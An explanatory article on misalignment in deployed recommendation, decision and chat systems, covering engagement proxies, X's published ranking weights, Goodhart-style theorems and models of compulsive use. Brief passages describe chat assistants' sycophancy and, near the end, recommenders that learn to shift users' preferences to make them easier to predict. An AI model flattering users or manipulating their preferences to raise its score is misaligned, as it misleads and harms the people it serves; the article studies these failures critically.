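# Aligning deployed recommendation, decision and chat systems with human values

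## What it means for a product in use to be misaligned

Many products in daily use contain software that makes choices on people's behalf, such as which post to show next, which applicant to interview, or how to answer a question. Alignment is the degree to which such a system's behaviour serves the goals and values of the people it exists to serve. The term comes from artificial intelligence research, much of which concerns future machines, but it also applies to products that companies have already released, particularly recommendation, decision and chat systems.

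Recommender systems select and order items, such as posts, videos and products, for each user. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, find them in social media, news aggregators, music and video streaming, online shopping and advertising, and note that, unlike search engines, they often work without a query from the user. Decision systems score people so that institutions can decide who gets care, benefits, a job or credit. Chat assistants reply to what users type.

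Developers give each system an objective, a quantity that they build or train it to maximize. The computer must calculate this quantity from recorded data, which rarely includes what people want from a news feed or a clinic. So developers use a proxy, a measurable substitute for what they care about. Misalignment starts when increasing the proxy no longer achieves more of what they care about.

### From a goal to a proxy

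Early recommenders asked people what they liked. GroupLens, built in the 1990s for the discussion forum Usenet, collected ratings with a single keystroke, and Netflix used stars. But *Beyond Engagement*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, notes that few people will rate everything they read or watch. Designers therefore turned to things that users did anyway, such as clicking a headline or buying a product. Economists would call this a move from stated preference, what people say they want when asked, to revealed preference, what they seem to want based on what they do.

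Engagement means users' recorded behaviour, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. A modern feed combines predictions of several such behaviours into one ranking score. Companies check changes to the feed with an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions on real users, and tend to keep the version that does better on the chosen measure.

Clickbait is an everyday example of misalignment. Early news recommenders in effect treated a click on a headline as a sign that the article was valuable to the user, but users also click on headlines that promise more than the article delivers. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, compares this to selling apples on looks alone, which would leave shoppers with beautiful apples that have no taste. Companies responded by measuring how long readers stayed on the page, which is a better proxy for value but still an imperfect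 one. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, warn that moving from clicks to time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

Hiring software has a similar difficulty. An employer wants people who will do the job well, but success at work is subjective and hard to measure. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, points out that evaluations of such software often use earlier hiring decisions instead. A high score then means roughly that an applicant resembles the people the employer used to hire. Coston cites Amazon's recruiting algorithm, which penalised applications from women's colleges.

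Suppose someone asks a chat assistant whether their business plan is sound. A reply that identifies the plan's weak point is more useful than praise, but less pleasant. Developers train these assistants partly on people's judgements of which reply they prefer, and people make those judgements on the spot, before they know how the plan will turn out. One result is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) adds that an assistant's effects build up over months of use, so a preference for one reply over another is weak evidence about the user's well-being. It compares this with recommenders, where "long-term value" has mostly meant retention, or whether users keep coming back.

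### A wrong target and a wrong prediction

Better models would not fix all of these problems, because a system can accurately predict the wrong variable. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health-care organisations, compares a system's ideal target, what it should predict, with its actual target, the variable it does predict.

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood from the light that the skin absorbs. Blood oxygen is the right target, but the device gets it wrong more often for Black patients, probably because its makers calibrated it mainly on white ones, so more varied data would help. The software that many health systems used to find patients in need of extra care had the wrong target, because it predicted future medical costs instead of medical need. It predicted costs accurately for both Black and white patients, and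 more data would only have improved those predictions.

In Coston's notation, Y\* is the outcome that the developer cares about, which nobody can observe, and Y is the proxy on record. The model's prediction from the data it has on each person, X, is f(X). A standard evaluation computes the expected loss E[ℓ(Y, f(X))], the average penalty for wrong predictions of Y. Because this loss does not include Y\*, it can fall to zero while the model still predicts Y\* poorly.

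The UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to detect welfare fraud. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the department used inaccuracies in claims as a proxy. Even a model that predicted inaccuracies perfectly would flag every claimant who had made an honest mistake on the form.

As a partial check, Coston proposes testing whether a model predicts acceptable proxies better than it predicts something it should not predict, such as race. On an admissions model, the test succeeded for gender and was inconclusive for race. Passing the test does not show that the acceptable proxies were good ones. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that establishing this requires a person who states the ideal target and holds the system to it.

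*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) describes another problem, which is that records contain only the outcomes that followed the decisions people actually made. A patient may look low-risk in the data because doctors treated them promptly, and a model that learns from such records may recommend against the treatment that kept the risk low. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) cites an ethnographic study of data scientists by Passi and Barocas, who found that choosing a target involved judgement and negotiation.

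Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that the recommenders behind feeds predict behaviour very well, and that quick, emotional reactions are the easiest behaviour to predict. On this account, the systems work as designed but are misaligned because they treat what users do as if it were what they want or value.

### Three gaps

People who call a feed misaligned may mean that it departs from the user's considered wishes, that what suits the user is bad for society, or that the company's aims conflict with the interests of both.

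Considered wishes are what someone would want on reflection, with time and information. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host, deciding whether to refill it, can't tell from this whether the guest loves chips or is hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

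In their model, the guest, or the user, has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. The user scrolls through items one at a time. After each item, the thoughtful side still wants more with probability *q*. An item is worth *v* on average to the thoughtful side until it has had enough, and nothing after that. Viewing an item also means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. Each item has a probability *p* of triggering the impulse to see the next one, whatever the thoughtful side wants.

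If *p* is zero, the user sees 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each, so longer sessions mean happier users. If *p* is above zero, the user sees another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average after having had enough.

For example, if *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, with no impulses, the average session is 10 items and the user gains 10.

- Better content raises *q* to 0.95. The session grows to 20 items and the gain to 20.
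- More compulsive content raises *p* to 0.9 instead. The session grows to 19 items and the gain shrinks to 1.

In an A/B test that compared session lengths, these two changes would score almost equally. If *p* rises further, to 0.95, the average visit would last 29 items and leave the user worse off by 9. The user's thoughtful side, which in the model decides whether to open the app, then stops opening it. Engagement climbs until the user abruptly quits, which is how Kleinberg and colleagues explain people who go "cold turkey".

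The industry calls something close to this "problematic use". Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in a Los Angeles trial in early 2026 that he did not believe people could be clinically addicted to social media. He used the term for people spending more time on Instagram than they feel good about, according to CBS News' *Mark Zuckerberg questioned on Meta's under-13 users and usage goals*.

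A product can satisfy all its users and still harm other people. Navigation software that sends drivers down a quiet street pleases the drivers but not the residents. Economists call such effects externalities, meaning costs or benefits that fall on people who never agreed to them. Korinek and Balwit (2022) base their account of AI on this idea in *Aligned with Whom?*. They call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals and socially aligned if it takes account of everyone it affects.

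Two of their examples involve the same imaginary recommender, which Mark builds to maximise engagement and which increases political polarisation. In the first, Mark is dismayed because he never wanted that, so the system has failed its operator and he has reason to fix it. In the second, he learns of the polarisation and carries on, so the system has served its operator but failed society. Although the software is identical, better engineering can help in the first case, while the second calls for norms or law.

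Korinek and Balwit's operator, however, is the company, not the user. A feed could be perfectly aligned in their direct sense and still serve its users badly, so the gap between the company's goals and its users' interests needs separate treatment. At the same trial, the plaintiff's lawyer produced a 2022 document of "milestones" in which average daily time on Instagram would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. *Takeaways* (Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that milestones were not goals and that time spent was a proxy for how Instagram compared with competitors. Whoever was right, a comparison with TikTok measures the company's success, not the user's. Staff incentives push in the same direction. KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, finds that employers often tie performance measures strongly to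 engagement.

A company's aims may not fully explain why its product is misaligned, so changing the business model may not be enough to fix it. Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform with no profit motive, whose only goal is to make users happy. It still goes wrong because it treats users' behaviour as their preference. Partnership on AI observes that engagement dominates recommendations even at public-interest news organisations such as the BBC.

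### Recommenders as an alignment problem

Treating feeds this way owes much to Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for debate about how to do the most good. They argued that the largest recommenders maximised what was easy to measure, such as clicks and time spent, which was only weakly related to what users cared about. An aligned recommender would lean towards what users would want "if they had more information and more time to deliberate".

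They argued mainly that recommenders offered practice for aligning far more capable AI, because researchers could already test ways of learning human values on systems with billions of users. They also tried to estimate the direct harm. People spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human time each year. If better alignment improved that time by 1 per cent, the gain would be worth a million years of healthy life annually. Vendrov expressed "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything". In October 2021, after a reader objected, a note was added to the essay conceding that the evidence of concrete harm from recommenders was weak and speculative.

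Vendrov and Nixon also co-wrote the 2021 paper with Jonathan Stray, although their employer decided to leave their names off earlier versions. In it, Stray and colleagues defined the "recommender alignment problem" as aligning recommendations with the goals of users, system designers and society as a whole. The essay had dealt mainly with users. The new definition made conflicts among the three groups part of the problem. The concern has since spread among people who build these systems. In *The 2nd Workshop on Human-Centered Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) state that accuracy, clicks and engagement no longer capture what matters to people. The workshop's organisers include staff of the Chinese video company Kuaishou.

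### The case for engagement

Some people dispute that engagement is such a bad measure. Nobody uses a system that produces no engagement, and it is somewhat presumptuous to tell adults that they do not want what they keep choosing. Cunningham, a former data scientist at social media platforms, reports that engineers often make this argument and regard judgements of quality as paternalistic.

He also has evidence from experiments, in which people with engagement-ranked feeds keep coming back more than people with chronological ones. The number of daily users is higher by single-digit percentages and time spent by double-digit percentages. When Meta gave some users a chronological feed for three months in 2020, their time on Facebook fell by 20 per cent and on Instagram by 10 per cent. He says platforms care about engagement mainly because it helps retain users, and would give up a good deal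 of it to keep users for longer. In his experience, most survey responses about content also correlate highly with engagement, though people often rate misinformation as "informative".

Zuckerberg made the argument to the jury by asking, if people were not having a good experience, "why would they keep using the product?", as quoted in WSKG's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026).

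The potato-chip model partly supports treating retention as evidence of a product's value. If the user's thoughtful side decides whether to open the app, then a user who returns must expect to gain something. But a user who gains 1 returns just as a user who gains 20 does, so retention can show that people wouldn't be better off without the product but reveals very little about how good it is. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, argues that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, but it makes no precise claim about welfare because different mechanisms could produce the same choices.

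Users may also open the app without thinking about it. If a user opens it out of habit, or is a child, the fact that they came back is much weaker evidence that they were glad to. The plaintiff in Los Angeles says she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine.

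## How a feed scores and orders posts

Most platforms do not reveal how they calculate the scores they use to order posts. Leaked documents described in *How Facebook Fills the Feed* show that Facebook gave different reactions different weights and changed those weights over the years. The best-documented case is X, formerly Twitter, which published parts of its ranking code in 2023 and much more in 2026.

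### From millions of posts to a few dozen

X's default feed, "For You", mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from accounts they don't follow. X (2026) describes the stages in the notes to its May 2026 code release. When someone opens the app, the software loads their recent activity and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidates, meaning posts that might appear. A store named Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies the ones from followed accounts.

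X uses a model named Phoenix to find posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. One half of the model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and the other half turns each post into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The total is high when the post resembles what the user has engaged with before, and the software keeps the posts with the highest totals. This step, called retrieval, has to be quick and rough because it cuts millions of posts to thousands, according to *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*.

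Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts and posts the user has already seen. They also remove posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted, and posts containing words the user has muted.

A slower part of Phoenix estimates the probability that the user will like each remaining post, reply to it, repost it, follow its author, mute its author, report it, and so on. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chat assistants, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. When the model scores a post, it can use the user's history but not the other candidates, so a post's score doesn't depend on which other posts are being considered.

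The software combines these probabilities into one score for each post, adjusts the scores for variety, and sorts the posts. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent, AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, finds that 50 posts remain after this stage and 35 reach the user. X selects the extra 15 because a last check for rule-breaking content comes after the ranking and removes some posts. The ad-placement software can then reorder the feed so that ads appear only beside posts advertisers would consider safe.

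### The formula

The combining step is a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁ × P(action 1) + *w*₂ × P(action 2) + … + *w*ₙ × P(action *n*)

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will take that action on this post. Each *w* is a weight that the company sets, positive for actions it wants more of and negative for actions such as muting and reporting. Doubling every weight would double every score and leave the order unchanged, so only the ratios between weights affect the order. If a reply has a weight of 5 and a like has a weight of 0.5, raising the chance of a reply by one percentage point adds as much to a post's score as raising the chance of a like by ten percentage points.

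Twitter first released its recommendation code in March 2023, a few months after Musk bought the company. The code lacked most of the parameters, but NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported that Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found the weights in a readme file. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, with another 75 added if the post's author then engaged with the reply. Negative feedback had a weight of −74 and a report −369. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* also lists weights of 12 for a click through to a profile and 0.005 for watching half of a video.

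Suppose that the feed has to choose between two posts for the same user. The probabilities here are invented, but the weights are Twitter's.

| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.01 | 0.135 | 0.08 | 1.080 |
| Reply that the author answers | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.750 |
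| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.002 | −0.148 | 0.01 | −0.740 |
| Score | | | 0.087 | | 1.115 |

Post B wins by a wide margin, although the user is a quarter as likely to like it and five times as likely to reject it. Likes barely affect the result. Post B wins because of replies, and it would still win without the points for an answered reply.

The weights of 75 and −74 almost cancel out, so a post's score doesn't fall if the user becomes one percentage point more likely to reject it and one percentage point more likely to start an exchange with its author. The formula also gives an angry reply as many points as a friendly one. Post B might be a good question or a provocation that people feel they must correct.

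### What X released in 2026

PPC Land (2026) reported that on 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish the code of X's new Grok-based ranking system within a week and every four weeks after that. Twitter's engineers had written hundreds of rules and signals by hand for the old system. With the January release, X claimed to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and to let the transformer learn from users' behaviour instead. X's notes gave the scoring formula and named fifteen actions that the model predicts, from likes to reports, but VentureBeat (2026) found that the company had redacted the weights.

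The first update in X's notes is dated 15 May, almost four months later. It added code for classifying content and placing advertisements, and a version of the pipeline that outsiders could run, with a miniature trained Phoenix model. The notes still listed fifteen predictions and gave no numbers for the weights.

X published the weights on 13 August. The release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. JOPR counts about sixty predictions in the release. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) has a long table of the weights, and its main values match those in Antipov's Russian report on the code, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). A Business Insider reporter's reading, summarised by Social Media Today, also agrees. The published weights are those X used in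 August, and the company can change them at any time.

| Action | 2023 weight | August 2026 weight |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author answers | 75 | not in the published tables |
| Copying the post's link | not in the published lists | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 for negative feedback | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | (as above) | −58.8 |
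| Blocking the author | (as above) | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

In 2023, X's feed ranking gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, and it now gives a reply ten times the weight of a like. Among familiar actions, copying a post's link now has the largest positive weight. People usually copy the link to send it to someone outside X.

The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that a viewer will like or report a post, not counts of past likes and reports. Existing likes affect the score only by helping the model predict what the next viewer will do. So the claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which people soon reached by dividing 234 by 0.5, is wrong. Antipov reports that X's developers added a comment to the code the next day, explaining that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. On those figures, the report term typically subtracts less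 than half of what the like term adds. It becomes decisive only for the few viewers for whom the model predicts an unusually high chance of a report.

X then adjusts the sum, and JOPR lists the adjustments in order. First, posts whose predicted negatives outweigh the positives drop below all the others. Next, one post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers may move up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, to give new authors some exposure. Then, if one author has several candidate posts, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent, the third 43.75 per cent, and so on down to a minimum of 25 per cent.

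Posts from strangers keep 75 per cent of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts that the user follows. Only original posts from followed accounts keep their full score. Finally, the software chooses a set from roughly the top 150 posts, balancing high scores against variety.

### How companies choose the weights

Engineers can check a model's predictions against whether users replied, and if the probabilities were wrong, more data or a better model may correct them. But someone at the company has to decide how many likes a reply is worth, because nothing in the records could establish that it is 27 or ten.

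Companies mostly choose the weights by A/B test. For example, engineers might raise the weight on replies for some users and keep the change if more of those users still open the app weeks later or stay longer. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an independent guide to the 2023 code, describes the weights as settings that engineers tune towards business goals such as retention and can change without writing new code.

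Twitter's staff also used experiments to track how often users saw posts from particular groups of authors, to avoid launching changes that harmed one group more than others. They explained this in a comment in the 2023 code, which The Daily Wire quoted.

The model learns from quick signals such as likes and replies, which arrive within seconds and belong to a particular post. Predicting retention directly would be harder, because whether someone is still using the app in three months depends on thousands of posts and on much else in their life, so it is weak evidence about any single post. The slower experiments determine how much each quick signal should count.

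This search can cover only a small part of the possible combinations of weights. Twenty weights with just two candidate values each allow about a million combinations, far more than any company could test on its users. Engineers change a few weights at a time, so the weights in use are the ones that did best in the tests they chose to run, and may not be the best even for the company's own purposes.

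The weights are also an imperfect guide to what the company values. X's developers explain in the code that each weight reflects both how much the company values an action and how often people take it. Copying a link is rare, so it needs a large weight to affect the score at all. Its weight of 20 therefore reflects both its rarity and its value to the company, and the number doesn't show how much is due to each.

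When two people follow each other, X adds a mutual-follow bonus of 15 to the weight on replies to their original posts, raising it from 5 to 20. JOPR points out that the bonus lifts only those friends' posts that the user seems likely to answer. X has decided that a conversation between people who know each other is worth four times as much as one between strangers, or at least that weighting it this way improves the company's metrics.

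One of those figures is the time a user will spend on a post. In October 2026 Musk announced a model that predicts this better, and another that retrieves posts people read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that he also shared a chart of "user active seconds", which he said were reaching new highs almost every day. X has not disclosed how much the new models influence the feed, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that nobody has independently verified the figures. In August each predicted second of viewing had a weight of only 0.004. If the prediction enters the sum in plain seconds, a predicted half minute of reading adds 0.12, slightly more than a 20 per cent chance of a like does.

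Kleinberg and colleagues' model showed that experimenters can't distinguish a compulsive feed from a good one if they measure success only by time spent. Even after a careful experiment, people must decide which trade-offs to accept when the measures disagree. For example, a new weight might lengthen visits but lead more people to mute each other.

### Where values enter

The two posts from the earlier example show how much the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose the predictions stay the same but the feed uses the August 2026 weights. The published tables have no entry for an answered reply, so that term drops out. If the user would reject a post by pressing "not interested", post A scores 0.064 and post B scores −0.007. Post A now ranks above post B, which falls to the bottom of the feed.

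The result depends on details that few users would think about. If the rejection were a block, which has a smaller penalty, post B would win narrowly, by 0.113 to 0.088. If the user and both authors followed each other, the mutual-follow bonus would put post B far ahead again, by 1.193 to 0.214. The model's predictions about the user are the same in all these cases, and only the company's view of what counts as a good outcome has changed.

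This is the main reason to look for a feed's values in its weights more than in its prediction model. Another reason comes from an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which argues that two models with different algorithms will behave much alike if they learn from the same data, because the patterns come from the users. Two companies with the same users could therefore expect similar predictions, and their feeds would differ mainly in how they used those predictions.

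Different types of engagement reflect different values, according to a study of X in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* described by 404 Media (2026). Moving weight from likes to replies therefore changes which values the feed rewards, even if the engineers were only trying to improve retention. A company could also add a term to the score for something other than engagement, such as the chance that the user would later call the post worth their time.

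Values also enter through retrieval and visibility rules. The weights only affect posts that retrieval finds, so training the retrieval model on posts that people finish reading is a choice about what deserves attention. JOPR finds that a stranger's post must pass 26 checks that X does not apply to posts from people the user follows. Some of these checks rely on spam detectors that X has set to catch as much spam as possible, even though they also catch innocent posts. X tolerates this mistake for strangers' posts because hiding something the user asked to see would be worse.

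### What published code cannot show

Outsiders can now read X's formula and most of its settings, but they cannot see whether the live feed uses them. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July 2026 to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matches the public code. In August X described a different test, in which researchers with early access trained and ran the Phoenix scoring system themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). That is good evidence that the code works, but it doesn't establish which code and weights were producing users' feeds at the time. Some settings also vary between experimental groups, so there may be no single current version.

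The code is also of limited use without the data. A programmer told *Fortune* that the 2023 release contained none of the trained models and was "all hat and no cattle" (Robison, 2023). X has since released the small trained model in May and the full training code in August, but the August release has synthetic data in place of users' real histories, which are private. An outsider can therefore calculate a score once given the probabilities, but can't find out what probabilities X's own model would assign to a particular person and post.

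The gap matters more now than it did in 2023. When engineers wrote the rules by hand, a reader could look for one that favoured a kind of author, but if a transformer has learned to favour that author from users' behaviour, the preference isn't written in any line of code. In Engadget's article *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that X's earlier releases gave only a pretence of transparency because nobody could use them to audit the system. The August release, which came after he spoke, addresses his complaint about redaction better than his complaint about auditing.

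Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X also withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, so that spammers could not learn to evade them. These systems can affect who sees a post, so outsiders cannot explain some cases of lost reach from the published code alone. As a partial remedy, X is piloting a tool that lets some users download a summary of the labels that may have limited their visibility over the past month.

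A configuration file also omits the reasons for its numbers. It records that a reply has a weight of 5, but not which other values X tried, which measure improved, or what got worse. To learn how a weight affects users, researchers have to observe or survey them, preferably in an experiment that changes the ranking for only some of them.

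## Why human values are hard to write into an objective

Even a company that wanted its feed to serve people would have to express that goal as a formula, and the formula would leave out some of what people care about. Their values are also hard to specify because people act against their own wishes, change their tastes in response to what they see, and disagree with one another.

### Values that the formula leaves out

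The usual form of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Clicks, for example, were a better sign of a good article before publishers started writing headlines to attract them. The law is a rule of thumb and doesn't predict how much harm will result. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more precise result about objectives that omit part of what people value.

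A small example shows how the harm arises. Suppose a feed divides 10 units of a user's attention between entertaining posts (*a*) and news of friends (*b*). The value to the user is √*a* + √*b*, so more of either helps, but each extra unit helps less than the one before. The company can measure only *a*, so its objective counts only *a*.

| *a* | *b* | Objective | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
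| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

Up to *a* = 5, the objective and the user's value rise together, and a company that surveyed its users at this stage would conclude that its objective worked. After that, the user's value falls, at first so slowly that nobody would notice. The last unit increase in *a* lowers that value by 0.84, more than the 0.47 gained by raising *a* from 1 to 5.

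Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers any number of attributes, meaning features of the world that a person cares about. The person is better off with more of each, but limited resources prevent the system from raising all of them at once. Each attribute has a minimum level. The objective includes some attributes and omits at least one. If the system reaches the state that is best for its objective, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum, because otherwise the system could have lowered it a little to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

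According to the theorem, fully optimising the objective pushes the person's welfare below any given level, whichever algorithm is used, if two conditions hold. The first is that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or bad for the person, which tends to hold when each attribute matters less the more of it there is. The second is that an attribute omitted from the objective can fall far enough.

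The example above meets only the first condition. News of friends can't fall below zero, and a user who gets none is still left with 3.16, so the loss is limited. A value such as health or public trust could fall much further.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also model a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers in the model optimise revenue and engagement quality. When they start from a chronological or random feed, total value rises, levels off and then falls below its starting level. The same happens with every other pair of attributes they could have chosen.

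The theorem describes a system that optimizes its objective as far as possible, but real companies stop earlier, if only because users complain. The theorem also doesn't help anyone work out how close a particular feed is to the peak. It is a good reason not to extrapolate from an objective's early success, but it is not evidence that any existing feed has passed the peak.

One remedy is to forbid the system from changing anything the objective omits. Every gain in the objective is then a real gain, but the designers would have to protect things they couldn't measure and perhaps hadn't thought of.

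Another remedy is to keep revising the objective. At *a* = 1, a little more *a* is worth three times as much to the user as a little more *b*. At *a* = 5 they are worth the same, and beyond that *b* is worth more. A designer who always rewarded whichever attribute mattered most would therefore stop rewarding *a* at the right point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this approach produces steady gains if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people check on it. If the system may be wasteful, only switching it off immediately guarantees that the user won't lose out.

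The proof assumes that whoever revises the objective knows what people currently care about most. Companies revise their objectives, as X did when it cut the weight on replies from 13.5 to 5, but they rely mainly on A/B tests of retention and time spent, which are also proxies for what people care about.

Economists suggest optimising less when only some of what matters can be measured. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on research into employees whose employer can measure only some of their tasks. A school that pays teachers by their students' test scores will get more test practice and less creative problem-solving. A fixed salary may serve the school better, even though test scores are easy to measure. By the same reasoning, a feed might improve if the company gave less weight to something its model predicts very well. However, weaker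 optimisation also gives up some of the early gains.

They also suggest widening the objective to include the company's overall results. For example, Google's photo software once tagged Black people as gorillas. A system trained only to tag photos accurately would count that as one error among many, whereas a system that also had to protect the company's reputation, staff and advertising revenue would treat it as a serious one. The wider objective would cover values that nobody had listed, but only where a harm eventually damages the company too, and many of the harms that Korinek and Balwit call failures of social alignment do not.

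### People who act against their own wishes

Suppose the designers left nothing out and wanted only to give each user what that user wants. They would still have to find out what that is, and behaviour is an unreliable guide. In the potato-chip model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the user's thoughtful side gains this much from an average visit:

gain = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term is what the user gains while still interested, and the second is what the user loses by viewing items on impulse after losing interest. The second term grows with *p*, the strength of the impulse to see one more item.

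With the earlier values of *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, engagement peaks when *p* is about 0.91. The average visit then lasts 20 items, twice as long as with no impulses, and the user gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that if a platform can change only how compulsive its content is, the most engaging feed leaves users indifferent between visiting and staying away. This is because less compulsive content would shorten their visits and more compulsive content would make them leave.

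However, compulsive content may also be more enjoyable, which the model represents by letting *v* rise with *p*. The results below use *v* = 2 + *p* and keep everything else the same.

| Feed | *p* | Items viewed | User's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compulsive pull | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Best for the user | 0.68 | 12.2 | 14.7 |
| Most engaging | 0.95 | 29.5 | 0 |

A feed with no compulsive pull is no longer best for users, so a rule against anything habit-forming would make them worse off. As with the entertaining posts, engagement and welfare improve together at first and then diverge. Here, though, the error is in counting viewing that the user didn't want, rather than in omitting a second good.

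Engagement can mislead even when users have perfect self-control. Suppose that one set of instructional videos is worth 3 per item and holds a viewer's interest for 5 items on average, while another is worth 1.5 per item and holds it for 10. The longer set takes twice as long to teach the same material, so if *W* is still 1, viewers gain only 5 from it, compared with 10 from the shorter set. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging feed is worse for users than the best one, either it is more compulsive or it holds their interest for longer with less valuable items.

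The same mathematics shows that the most engaging feed is close to the best one when no content is very compulsive and all of it has roughly the same value. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. Session lengths don't show whether a platform is serving salad or chips. Clicks don't show this either, so a user's own browser plug-in would have the same problem if it used them to reorder the feed.

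Their main suggestion is to ask people. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then starts to fall, the content is probably valuable but compulsive, and the platform could help users to stop. Break reminders make a feed less compulsive but also less valuable on average, so they help most where the content is highly compulsive. A platform could also ask users how long they had wanted to stay and compare the answers with how long they stayed. Researchers have asked Twitter users which posts they wanted to see.

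Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues recommend using them to decide how much to trust engagement, not to replace it. Survey answers can also become a bad target. A platform could reduce regretted viewing to zero by driving all its users away, and in the table above, the feed with the least regret is not the one that benefits users most.

The model's most debatable assumption is that the thoughtful side's wishes are the person's real ones. The model gives no weight to the impulsive side's pleasure, but someone who enjoys half an hour of silly videos might object to counting it as a pure loss. The assumption is easier to accept when people consistently wish they had stopped sooner than when they merely think they ought to have been reading a book. The results are also theoretical, since Kleinberg and colleagues did not estimate *p* for any real feed. They show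 how longer use can go with lower welfare, but not how often it does.

### Preferences that the system changes

Asking people what they want is less helpful if the system has already influenced their answers. A recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning about its users, or by changing them so they are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study what happens when an algorithm alters the data it will later receive. A news site full of inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away, and may make the remaining readers more interested in such stories. Either change will improve the recommender's predictions, although the model has learned nothing new.

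Such influence isn't always harmful. For example, a good collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. The worry is influence that improves the score in a way the designers never intended. Developers might expect to avoid this by rewarding a model only for the next click, since the gains from changing a user come later.

Krueger and colleagues tested that expectation with deliberately simple tasks. In one, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately and gained it a full point at the next step. A program that maximized only its immediate reward should never cooperate, and programs given ordinary training almost never did.

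The researchers then added population-based training, in which developers train many copies of a program at once and regularly replace the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Each program's training still gave no weight to the future, but selection among programs favoured those that had benefited from their earlier choices.

The third experiment simulated a news recommender. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers came back more often if the top article suited them. Over 20 trials, selection made the recommenders accurate sooner and sped up changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers. The audience typically shrank to a single type of reader after a few hundred steps. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that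 less accurate ones couldn't exploit their influence on readers.

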